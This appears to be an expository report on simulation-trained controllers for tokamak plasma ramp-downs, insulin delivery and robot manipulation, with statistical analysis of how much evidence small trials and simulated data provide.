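The team retrained the model and redesigned the schedule after discharges 1, 3, 4 and 5. Each round took less than ten hours on one processor. At first, reinforcement learning produced much the same plan as the human operators, who reduced the heating while holding the current steady so that the density could fall. By discharge 7, it had produced a schedule that lowered the current immediately without reaching the density limit.

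The disruption in discharge 4 came from a type of error that was not varied in training. The schedule would have been acceptable if the plasma had followed it exactly, but the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, and the vertical instability began to grow about ten times as fast.

For the next design, the researchers added random gap errors to the simulated plasmas. The new schedule shrank the plasma less, which probably kept it closer to the outer wall, where the wall could help hold it steady. Discharge 6 had similar gap errors, but its stability hardly changed. The older schedule was more stable with no gap error but did worse on the real machine, the same pattern as with the forestry vehicle.

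This is an encouraging example of learning from a single failure, but it depended on a machine that could survive the failure. ITER's operators would need to identify such errors before a full-power discharge. Published designs for ITER's ramp-down also shrink the plasma greatly, so Wang and colleagues' result is a specific reason to test them against errors in the plasma's position.

### What so few discharges can show

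Wang and colleagues compared the current and energy at which the plasma ended with those in the five earlier high-performance discharges. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the discharges together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups as clearly. Wang and colleagues' preprint gives the p-values:

| Discharges compared with the earlier five | Final current | Final energy |
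|---|---|---|
| Seven, without the two spent on the software fault | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| All nine | 0.12 | 0.0020 |

The improvement in energy is significant with or without the two debugging discharges. There are 792 ways to choose five discharges out of 12, so the lowest p-value the two-sided test can give for seven against five is 2/792, or 0.0025. The energy result has this p-value, so all seven discharges ended with less energy than any of the earlier five. The improvement in current is significant only without the two debugging discharges. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the method, because the fault was in older software, but a new machine will have software faults too.

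The comparison has other weaknesses. All five earlier ramp-downs were incomplete, so they set a low standard. The team kept changing the schedule, so the nine discharges were not repeated trials of one method. The optimised discharges also came later, and a tokamak's behaviour drifts as the condition of its walls changes. Wang and colleagues urge caution because of this drift and the small sample. In the MIT article, Wang is more confident and says the team did "much better across the board".

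The last five discharges all ended safely. At 95% confidence, five independent successes are compatible with a chance of disruption as high as 45%. The experiment is good evidence that the method can produce a safe ramp-down, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often the method would fail.

The schedules were also simple enough that the team thought a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. If so, the fast, data-efficient model contributed more than reinforcement learning did.

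### Extrapolating by 20%

For the last two discharges, the team raised the current by about 20%, from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes. TCV had no recorded ramp-downs from a high-performance plasma at the higher current. The researchers made their predictions before the experiment, so they could not adjust the model to fit the result, but they published the predictions only afterward.

In discharge 9, most measurements fell within the predicted range, and the predictions of energy and density were accurate. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape. Discharge 8 differed more from the predictions because it lost heating power and began its ramp-down with a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the layers of the magnetic field. The model included neither problem. The discharge still ended safely, but Wang and colleagues call this fortunate, so the safe ending is weak evidence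 that the model is accurate.

The extrapolation was also limited. Only 44 discharges met the 200,000-ampere limit for fine-tuning, so most of the training discharges apparently had higher currents than the test. The new element was the combination of this current with high pressure and a density near the limit.

An error in the formula for τ, the confinement time, matters more the further the current is from the training data. If training gets the exponent α wrong by 0.2, moving from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes makes the predicted τ wrong by a factor of 1.21^0.2, or about 4%, which is well within the variation the team allowed for. SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, is planned to run at 8.7 million amperes, where the same mistake would make τ wrong by a factor of 2.3.

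A small change in operating conditions can sharply change the risk of disruption. At JET, operators raised the current in one type of discharge from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, roughly 15%, and the share of discharges that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%. If half of all ramp-downs in the new TCV conditions disrupted, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time.

Smooth formulas such as the one for τ cannot predict an instability that appears only above a threshold. The TCV model also leaves out tearing modes and impurity build-up, both of which have caused many disruptions at JET.

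Wang and colleagues therefore propose to extend a machine's range gradually. Operators would raise the performance a little, measure the new ramp-downs, retrain the model and design the next schedule. Eight steps of 20% would take a machine from 2 million to 8.6 million amperes. The model would only have to predict one step ahead, and retraining could correct a slightly wrong exponent before the error grew. But disruptions become more damaging with each step, so operators can learn from failures without serious damage only at the beginning. Later, they would have to learn mainly from successful ramp-downs that came close to a limit.

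### Live control on DIII-D

Researchers in the United States have been working on live control. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's announcement about PACMAN, a system that runs several learned models and controllers together on DIII-D. PACMAN typically reads the sensors, makes predictions and issues new commands every 20 milliseconds.

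*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator took full control of the plasma's heating, within fixed limits. In another, a network estimated the risk of a tearing mode, which the TCV model could not do. When the estimate passed 10%, PACMAN aimed one of the machine's microwave heaters at the place where the instability would form. At 20% it re-aimed a second heater, and it re-aimed more as the estimate rose further. A false alarm therefore did far less harm than it would in a system that ends the discharge.

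The network gave about 200 milliseconds' warning in one experiment, according to Nuclear News. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, reports predictions more than 500 milliseconds ahead. These results show what the controllers can do, but the PACMAN paper does not compare disruption rates with and without them.

PACMAN checks the sensor readings for errors and keeps every command between a minimum and a maximum. If a controller lacks valid data, or two controllers issue conflicting commands, PACMAN sends no new command. Rothstein and colleagues admit that inaction "can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action", and suggest that a future version could start a prepared ramp-down instead. Schedules like those from TCV might work for this if they covered the plasma's state at the time of the fault.

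PACMAN is also too slow to stop a vertical displacement event, which can develop in under a millisecond. A ramp-down that keeps the plasma away from that instability would still be useful on a machine with live control.

New models are now fairly quick to add. In Hale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, Rothstein says that the first model took months to install, that the second took a couple of days, and that the team could retrain and replace a model within a week. Gradually extending a machine's operating range would require retraining at about that pace.

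### Plans for SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems partly funded the TCV work, and MIT reports that Wang's team is working with the company on similar tools for SPARC. The 2024 study had already designed ramp-downs for SPARC in simulation. It trained a model on 336 simulated ramp-downs, then trained a policy to bring the current from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million, a level at which existing tokamaks have operated safely.

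That policy takes the safety limits as inputs. If early experiments show that a limit is too loose, engineers can enter a stricter one and generate new schedules within seconds, without retraining. They could also prepare a library of schedules for different conditions and check each one before use. In simulation, the policy mostly respected the limits, but it could not meet a strict limit on how fast the plasma lost energy. The researchers suspect that no schedule could meet it in some conditions, because the plasma loses so much energy when it drops out of high-confinement mode.

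MIT's *ML-Driven Trajectory Design and Active Disruption Avoidance* describes plans to build such libraries for SPARC and to try live control of ramp-downs on existing machines such as TCV. The first SPARC schedules will have to rely on simulation because SPARC has no discharge data of its own.

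## Insulin controllers tested on simulated patients

Developers of insulin pumps also start by testing controllers in simulation, because a controller's mistakes can injure the wearer. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin damages organs over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid within hours, while too much can make a person lose consciousness the same day. Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted simulated patients in place of animals for some tests of these controllers.

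### Sensor, algorithm and pump

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube, and an algorithm that sets the dose every few minutes. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Current systems are hybrids that adjust background insulin automatically but still require the user to dose for meals (*Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes*). They also rely on the user to announce exercise (Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

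*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes two main types of algorithm. A PID controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model-predictive control uses a model of the patient to predict the effects of various doses, gives the best one, and repeats the calculation a few minutes later. Prediction helps because insulin acts slowly and a pump cannot remove what it has already delivered. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, approximate insulin's remaining activity as a straight line that falls to zero over four hours, so 4 units given two hours ago count as 2 units now.

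### Dangers that researchers can't freely provoke

A severe low is a drop in blood sugar so deep that the person needs someone else's help, and it can cause seizures or death. A blocked tube can make blood sugar dangerously high, because a pump user has no reserve of long-acting insulin. Exercise makes insulin more effective, so a dose that was right for an afternoon at a desk may be too large for a run.

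Researchers can stage milder versions of these accidents. In a 2025 trial of a fully automated insulin delivery system, participants completed 82 supervised exercise sessions. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 16 of those sessions, and the participants had to stop and take sugar. Glucose never fell below 54, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the sugar.

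Some dangers arise while the algorithm is not in control. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on an early home trial in which the system stopped unintentionally every 12 hours on average, often because the pump was disconnected or the sensor was unavailable. Infusion sets failed four times. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which the only severe episode of low blood sugar in the automated period occurred while the algorithm wasn't running. A simulated test in which the controller always runs would miss such an event.

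### Three hundred simulated patients

The standard simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It links a simulated patient, sensor, controller and pump. The patient is a set of equations that treat the stomach, gut, blood and tissues as connected tanks. In outline, glucose in the blood changes at the rate

dG/dt = meal absorption + liver output − use by the body − loss in urine.

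Insulin lowers the liver's output of glucose and increases the body's use of it. Further equations describe how insulin gets from under the skin into the blood, and the simulator adds errors to the sensor and pump.

Each patient is a list of values for the constants in these equations. The developers drew the values from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes, and produced 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* notes that they used a joint distribution, which preserves the relationships between values. Drawing each value separately could produce a small child with a large adult's insulin needs. Simulating a day of treatment takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

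In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical studies of closed-loop insulin control, which come before tests on people, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Developers could therefore skip the animal experiments but not the human trials, and the FDA's decision did not approve any particular controller. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the scope somewhat more broadly as "certain insulin treatments", including new types of insulin and glucose sensors, but still only for preclinical trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people, and recommends using it to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

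### Copying an existing controller

Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia had an insulin controller that uses model-predictive control, which means solving an optimisation problem for every dose. To transfer it into a neural network, the group ran the controller for about 4.5 million simulated days, with many kinds of bodies and habits, and trained the network to give the same doses (described in Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*). The network needs 1.4 milliseconds per dose instead of 8.3, which makes it easier to fit into a small pump.

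This is imitation learning, but the operator is a program, so the group could run it in any situation the simulator can produce, including emergencies, and record its response. The 4.5 million days amount to more than 12,000 years.

The simulator's errors also do less harm here than in reinforcement learning. A simulated patient may respond unrealistically to insulin, but the network is still trained to copy the dose the old controller would give for those readings. The old controller defines the correct dose in both domains, so the joint error λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can be close to zero. The remaining risk is the distance d between the domains, because real patients may produce sequences of readings that no simulated patient did.

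Copying a controller gives no reason to expect the copy to be safer. If the original gives too much insulin before unannounced exercise, an accurate copy will too. Kovatchev hopes later versions will learn from the wearer's own data, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). Agreement with the original would then no longer be evidence of safety.

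### From a hotel to a week at home

Kovatchev and colleagues tested the network in 2024 on 15 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each spent 20 hours in a hotel with the network and 20 hours with the original controller, in random order. The group has since tested a newer network, AIDANET, which can work without meal announcements:

| Trial | People | Time on the network | Time in range, network and comparison | Time below 70 mg/dL, network and comparison |
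|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, 2024 | 15 | 20 hours | 86.08% and 87.25% | 1.88% and 1.79% |
| Miniature network, 2025 | 6 | 7 days | 66.4% and 63.3% | 1.6% and 0.9% |
| Fully automated, 2025 | 34 | 12 days | About 6 points higher with the network | Network non-inferior |

In the first trial, time below range differed by about one minute in 20 hours. The trial was too small to establish formally that the network was no worse, but it met the targets the group had set in advance.

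The other two trials compared AIDANET with the participants' usual treatment, so they test a new system as well as a new network. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports the smaller trial, in which time below range rose by about 10 minutes a day. With six people, this could easily be chance. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* summarises the larger trial, which ran for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Average glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL, and the participants gave themselves no mealtime doses.

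The group also compared the miniature network's doses with those of the larger version. On recorded data, 99% of doses differed by less than 0.032 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day. The agreement below 70 mg/dL provides limited reassurance, because the insulin that causes low glucose usually enters the body an hour or more earlier, when glucose is still normal or high.

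### How many severe lows a short trial would find

The hotel trial recorded no adverse events, but it would probably have recorded none even with a far more dangerous controller. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* gives a rate of 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years for users of two commercial systems, or one per person in about 55 years. Fifteen people for 20 hours make 300 hours, which is 0.034 patient-years. The expected number of severe lows is therefore

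0.034 × 0.0182 ≈ 0.0006.

If the network were 100 times as dangerous as the commercial systems, the trial would still have had a 94% chance of finding no severe lows. By the rule of three, 300 hours without one rule out only rates above one per 100 hours, about 4,800 times the published rate. The later trials were longer but still far too short:

| Time on the controller | Patient-years | Expected severe lows |
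|---|---|---|
| Hotel trial | 0.034 | 0.0006 |
| Miniature network | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Fully automated system | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 people for a year | 1,000 | 18 |

The published rate is uncertain. The study assigned 129 people to automated delivery for six months, so the rate probably reflects a single severe low. The 95% interval for one event runs from about 0.05 to 10 per 100 patient-years. Even at 10, the expected number of severe lows in the hotel trial would have been below 0.004.

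Good average control cannot fill this gap. Suppose the network copies the old controller well, except that once in 10,000 hours an unusual series of readings makes it give 5 units too much insulin. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, that mistake lowers it by 200 mg/dL. It would cause about 88 severe lows per 100 patient-years, nearly 50 times the published rate. Yet it would have only a 3% chance of happening during 300 hours. It would also add 0.0005 units an hour to the average difference between the two controllers' doses, which was 0.031 in the hotel trial.

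A developer would need 165 patient-years without a severe low to show that a new controller's rate is no higher than 1.82 per 100 patient-years. A randomised comparison would need about 1,300 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. TrialX's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a longer home trial with four-week phases as recruiting, but it would take more than 2,000 such phases to reach 165 patient-years.

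Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment, including the hotel trial and the miniature-network trial, and concluded that the systems appear safe. For severe lows, the trials of neural-network controllers support only the weaker claim that none proved grossly dangerous. Pooling trials helps, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a similar risk of severe lows across commercial systems. But severe lows are so rare that trials can find similar risks simply because they are too small to detect a difference.

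### Learning doses from another controller's records

Reinforcement learning can look for better doses instead of only copying. Letting it experiment on patients would be unethical, so Emerson and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from existing records. They generated about 208 days of records for each of 30 simulated patients, using a well-tuned PID controller with some random variation added to its doses.

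The main difficulty is that a network can greatly overestimate the value of a dose that the records do not contain, and no trial corrects it. The most successful method, TD3-BC, adds a penalty for departing from the recorded dose a. In each recorded state s, it looks for a policy π that maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the estimated future reward and λ here sets how much that estimate counts. Suppose Q wrongly rises by 2 points for every extra unit of insulin and λ is 0.1. The policy then gains 0.2x − x² by adding x units, which is greatest at x = 0.1. Without the penalty, it would choose the largest dose available.

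The researchers tested each method for 10 simulated days at a time:

| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Runs that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TD3-BC (offline) | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ (offline) | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL (offline) | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN (online) | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC halved the time below range, and nearly all of that gain came from the simulated children, whose time below range fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. BCQ kept patients in range slightly longer but more than doubled their time below it, and still earned more reward than the PID controller. The reward penalises a reading of 50 mg/dL about three times as heavily as one of 250, so a policy can earn more reward by preventing four hours at 250 even if it adds an hour at 50. The failure column counts only glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL,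 although a level below 40 is already life-threatening.

When TD3-BC learned from the records of a worse-tuned PID controller, it improved on that controller, but its time below range was 8.1 percentage points higher than when it learned from the best one. Records from patients whose current treatment works badly would be the riskiest to learn from, even though these patients have the most to gain from a new controller.

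SAC-RNN learned by trial and error on the simulated patients, and other studies have reported much better results from that approach. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* lists one such study, also with 30 simulated patients, in which total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. Emerson and colleagues attribute SAC-RNN's poor result mainly to their use of the final version of each policy. Earlier researchers had tested the policy throughout training and kept the best version. Doing that in a hospital would mean trying the bad versions on patients too.

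Insulin controllers can also be trained on hospital records instead of a simulator. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained a dosing policy on records from 5,228 patients, and the policy's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians'. But the estimate is for doses the patients did not receive, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

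### Exercise, illness and time of day

Simulated patients vary less than real ones. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn. Emerson and colleagues note that almost all such simulators still leave out exercise, stress and illness. Their own tests included missing sensor readings and overestimated meals, but not blocked tubes.

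Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL and one unit of insulin normally lowers it by 40. A controller gives 2 units to bring it to 120. If the person then goes for a run that doubles the effect of the insulin, glucose falls to 40. In a simulator without exercise, the same dose is right, so a policy trained there would not learn to give less.

An extra sensor can help a controller respond to exercise. Rodrigues and colleagues describe one that estimates exertion from a smartwatch and reduces insulin automatically. During 12 hours in a clinic, participants' glucose was below range 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a system that asked them to confirm exercise, but the trial was too small to establish whether the difference was real.

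Developers can also fit the simulator to one person. *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control*, from the University of Virginia, describes a six-month study in which a simulated copy of each participant helped to adjust the controller every two weeks. Time in range rose from 72% to 77%. The participants' own data can correct how the simulator models their ordinary days, but most people would not have a severe low in six months, so their data would include no example of one.

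## How much real data simulated data can replace

Developers who train on simulated patients, roads or plasmas still have to decide how much real data to collect. Researchers have measured this trade-off most directly with robot arms, because they can train the same robot on different mixtures of real and simulated data and count how often it succeeds. They usually train one policy on both kinds of data at once, which is called co-training.

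### What a sample costs and what it is worth

The total cost of the training data is

C = n_r c_r + n_s c_s + F,

where n_r and n_s are the numbers of real and simulated samples, c_r and c_s are their unit costs, and F is the cost of building the simulator. In the robot experiments, a sample is a demonstration, meaning one recorded run of a task for the policy to imitate. Where collecting data is dangerous, c_r should also include wear and the expected cost of accidents.

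Simulated demonstrations are usually much cheaper. *SimWeaver* (2026) reports a cost of $0.03 for a usable simulated demonstration and $2.71 for a real one. In *DemoFoundry*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write the simulation programs and a video model make the images look real. They estimate that this costs $9 to set up a task and $0.765 per demonstration, compared with $2.42 per demonstration when a person steers the robot, so simulation becomes cheaper at the sixth demonstration. But their estimate leaves out the cost of training the video model on 1,884 matched pairs of real and simulated videos. A developer starting from nothing would have to include that cost in F.

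Demonstrations that are faster to produce may also teach a policy less. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) measured how long it took to produce demonstrations. Their system needed 36 minutes of preparation for one task and 95 for another, then a few seconds per demonstration, so it became faster overall than a human operator after 73 and 168 demonstrations, respectively. On the easier task, the better of two policies succeeded in 14 of 15 trials after 1,000 generated demonstrations, and in 13 of 15 after 100 real ones. On the harder task, the weaker policy succeeded in 1 of 15 trials with generated data and 4 of 15 with real data. Using more than 500 generated demonstrations did not improve its performance.

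To measure how much real data simulated data can replace, a developer can plot the success rate on the real system against the number of real training samples, with a separate curve for each amount of simulated data. The horizontal gap between two curves at a given success rate is the number of real samples that the additional simulated data replaces. Researchers also compare initial performance before any training on the real system, final performance, and the training time needed to reach a chosen performance threshold.

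*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines similar measures for safety. The safety jump-start is how much closer to the safety limit a policy starts because of transfer, and the change in time to safety is how much sooner it gets within the limit. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10 per episode. A policy learning from scratch starts at 60 and reaches 10 after 200,000 steps, while a transferred policy starts at 25 and reaches 10 after 50,000. The safety jump-start is 35, and the transferred policy becomes safe 150,000 steps sooner. If it had started at 8, already within the limit, the jump-start would be 50, the distance from 60 to the limit.

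Both measures use average cost, so a policy can score well on both and still have rare, serious accidents.

### Ten real demonstrations and two thousand simulated ones

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied a single task in depth. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position, guided by two cameras. A person recorded the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. The team tried 500 and 2,000 simulated demonstrations with several mixing ratios, and tested each policy 20 times on the real robot:

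| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

Linear interpolation between the real-only results suggests that a policy would need about 90 real demonstrations to succeed in 14 of 20 trials. By that estimate, the simulated data replaced about 80 real demonstrations, using at most 25 simulated demonstrations for each real one replaced. These figures are rough because the 95% interval for 14 successes in 20 trials is 46% to 88%, and picking the best of several mixtures tends to exaggerate the gain. The gain itself is not in doubt, since every mixture beat real data alone when there were 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

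The team then replaced the real robot with a second, different simulator, so that they could test each policy 200 times. They used up to 4,000 demonstrations from the original simulator, and the gains levelled off within that range. More data from the target raised the level at which this happened. Before levelling off, the error in the policy's actions followed

error ∝ n_s^(−0.285) n_t^(−0.587),

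where n_t is the number of demonstrations from the target. By this formula, a developer who halves the target data needs about 4.2 times as much simulated data to keep the same error. Halving it again requires another factor of 4.2, so the exchange rate gets worse as real data becomes scarcer. The formula also has no plateau, so it is too optimistic about very large amounts of simulated data.

Wei and colleagues explain the plateau by looking at which training examples most resembled the policy's actions. When the policy ran on the real robot, most of these examples were real, although the training set contained ten times as many simulated examples as real ones. The policy relied on simulation mainly in positions that the real demonstrations had missed. Once simulation has filled those gaps, further simulated examples add little.

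### Six tasks on two robots

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, covered more tasks. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each task on a robot arm in a kitchen, and 20 for each task on a humanoid. To these they added demonstrations from simulations built to resemble the real task, 10,000 per arm task and 1,000 per humanoid task. They also added general simulated data from different tasks, with 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

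| Task | Real only | With similar simulation | With general simulation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid: shelve a milk carton | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour out a ball | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
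| Average of the six | 45% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

The cabinet door accounts for a good part of the average gain. Without it, adding similar simulation still raises the average from 52% to 78%.

Success depended on both the amount of simulated data and its share of the training mixture. Reducing the number of simulated demonstrations from 10,000 to 500 lowered success on the sink task from 67% to 53%, and reducing it from 1,000 to 100 lowered success with the cup from 95% to 75%. The cup policy did best when 99% of its training examples were simulated. At higher shares its success rate fell as low as 60%, so even a very small proportion of real data made a large difference.

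Simulation also helped where real data was missing. The team removed the real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots there. Adding simulated data raised the arm's success rate from 11% to 28% and the humanoid's from 43% to 100%. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) found the same pattern with 100 real demonstrations and about 1,500 simulated ones. Success rose from 52% to 86%, with most of the gain in conditions that the real data did not cover.

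### Which mismatches do the most harm

In the pushing experiments, accurate physics mattered more than accurate appearance. A policy trained with exact physics did 15.5% better than one trained with the mildest physical mismatch, while shifting the colours had little effect. This is unsurprising because pushing depends on friction and contact.

Perfect simulated images helped the policy when the simulator's physics was exact, but made it slightly worse when the physics was wrong. In the second case, the policy could no longer distinguish simulation from reality, although the two required different actions. Labeling each example as simulated or real restored its performance.

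*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Co-training works best when the network represents what simulated and real scenes share but can still distinguish them. A network that represents the two completely differently learns nothing about one from the other, while one that represents them identically mixes up their actions, which causes negative transfer.

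One training method labels each demonstration as real or simulated and encourages the model to represent the rest of the scene similarly in both. It was tested on three difficult tasks, with 30 trials per task, using 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations for each. Training on the real data alone gave 25 successes in 90 trials, ordinary co-training on both kinds of data gave 46, and the new method gave 63. The last two totals use the best of three data mixtures for each task, so they are probably a little high.

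Appearance can matter much more in other tasks. In Maddukuri and colleagues' study, a badly placed simulated camera lowered success from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the cup task. Wang and colleagues kept the simulated movements the same and changed only the images. With only 50 real demonstrations, their stronger policy succeeded in 62% of trials. Adding 100 ordinary simulated demonstrations raised success to just 63%, but adding 100 with realistic images raised it to 82%. How much real data a simulated demonstration can replace therefore depends on the task and the simulator, including how realistic its images are.

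### More data of the same kind

Simulated data can still help when real data is plentiful. Maddukuri and colleagues found that it helped even with 400 real demonstrations. In driving, *SimScale* (2025) found that the gains from simulated data hardly shrank as the real data grew from 10,000 scenes to 100,000, though the simulated data grew in proportion.

Mixing real and simulated data worked less well in other studies. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials of one task, fewer than with 800 simulated demonstrations alone. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one type of policy never succeeded at two of the tasks with any mixture, so simulated data could not replace real data for that policy on those tasks.

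Results also conflict on the order of training. Wei and colleagues did better by mixing simulated and real data than by training on simulation and then fine-tuning on real demonstrations. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), which also used recordings of people, reports the opposite, with 75% success for training in stages and 55% for mixing everything at once.

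*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found that, with a fixed set of simulated scenes, success levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Success rose again when the system added corrective demonstrations that started from runs where the policy had failed. More varied scenes also helped, even with the same number of demonstrations.

### A simulator that is good enough for exploring

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a working policy can still make each real sample more useful. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, start from the idea that a robot can explore with a less accurate model than it needs to succeed at the task. For example, a robot needs an accurate model of friction to push a puck to an exact place, but it can use a rough one to hit the puck in many different ways and find out how it slides.

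A simplified version of the paper's theoretical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and pressing the left one 20 times in a row earns a large reward. The simulator is correct except at the last step, where it gives no reward, so a policy trained in it to maximize reward always presses the right button, which earns a small reward. On the real machine, random pressing would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. A policy trained in the simulator to visit every possible state would already have learned to complete the sequence, so it would find the large reward on the real machine.

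Their theorem covers cases where the simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. It requires

ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³).

Here ε_sim is the largest total variation error in the simulator's transitions, H is the number of steps, and A is the number of possible actions. The transitions depend on d underlying features, and λ measures how easily a policy can reach the hardest-to-reach feature in the simulator. If the condition holds, exploration policies followed by random actions collect enough real data to find a policy as close to the best as the developer wants. The random actions are necessary because policies that cover everything in the simulator may still miss something important in reality.

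With 20 steps, two actions, four features and λ = 0.1, the theorem requires the simulator's error to be below about 2.4 in a million in every state. The number of real episodes it requires also grows with H¹⁶, where H is the number of steps, and for 20 steps this factor alone exceeds 10²⁰. The theorem proves that exploration can avoid exponential growth in the amount of real data, but its requirements are too extreme to use for planning an experiment.

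The robot results are better practical evidence. A real arm had to push a 75-millimetre-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained directly in simulation failed, even with domain randomisation. The robot then continued learning on real data. It failed to learn the task in all six runs when such a policy collected that data, but succeeded in all six when 15 exploration policies collected it. If the two methods were equally good, chance would divide six successes and six failures this way only once in 924 times.

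A car or an insulin pump cannot explore as freely as a robot learning to hit a puck, because its mistakes can hurt people. Yang and colleagues therefore train an exploration policy, called a guide, in a controlled source task where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns to explore widely while keeping its expected safety cost within a limit. In the target task, the guide collects the first data, and a second policy imitates it until the second policy is safe enough to act alone. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task, provided that the source task reproduces everything relevant to safety and its cost limit is at least as strict. A driving simulator that overestimates tire grip in skids would violate the first condition.

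### Choosing real experiments that are probably safe

Safe active learning chooses real experiments one at a time. A statistical model predicts how informative each possible experiment would be and how likely it is to be safe. The engineer runs the most informative one that passes a safety threshold, then updates the model.

Without source data, safe sequential learning stays close to the experiments it started with. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) show that the method's model becomes less certain farther from its data, so distant settings never qualify as safe enough to try. If an engine runs safely at low and high speeds but vibrates dangerously in between, a method that starts at low speed will never reach the safe high speeds. Li and colleagues add plentiful source data from a related system, such as a simulator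 or an earlier product, and model the two systems together. In their experiments, this approach found separate safe regions and needed less data from the target system.

Suppose the model treats safety as a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where any score above 0 is safe. Far from the target data, it gives a setting a 50% chance of being safe. If the source system scored 1 at that setting, the chance rises to 99.9% when the correlation between the systems is 0.95, but only to 72% when it is 0.5. Whether to run the experiment therefore depends heavily on the estimated correlation. At first, the engineer can estimate it only from the region already known to be safe, and the two systems may agree there but differ elsewhere.

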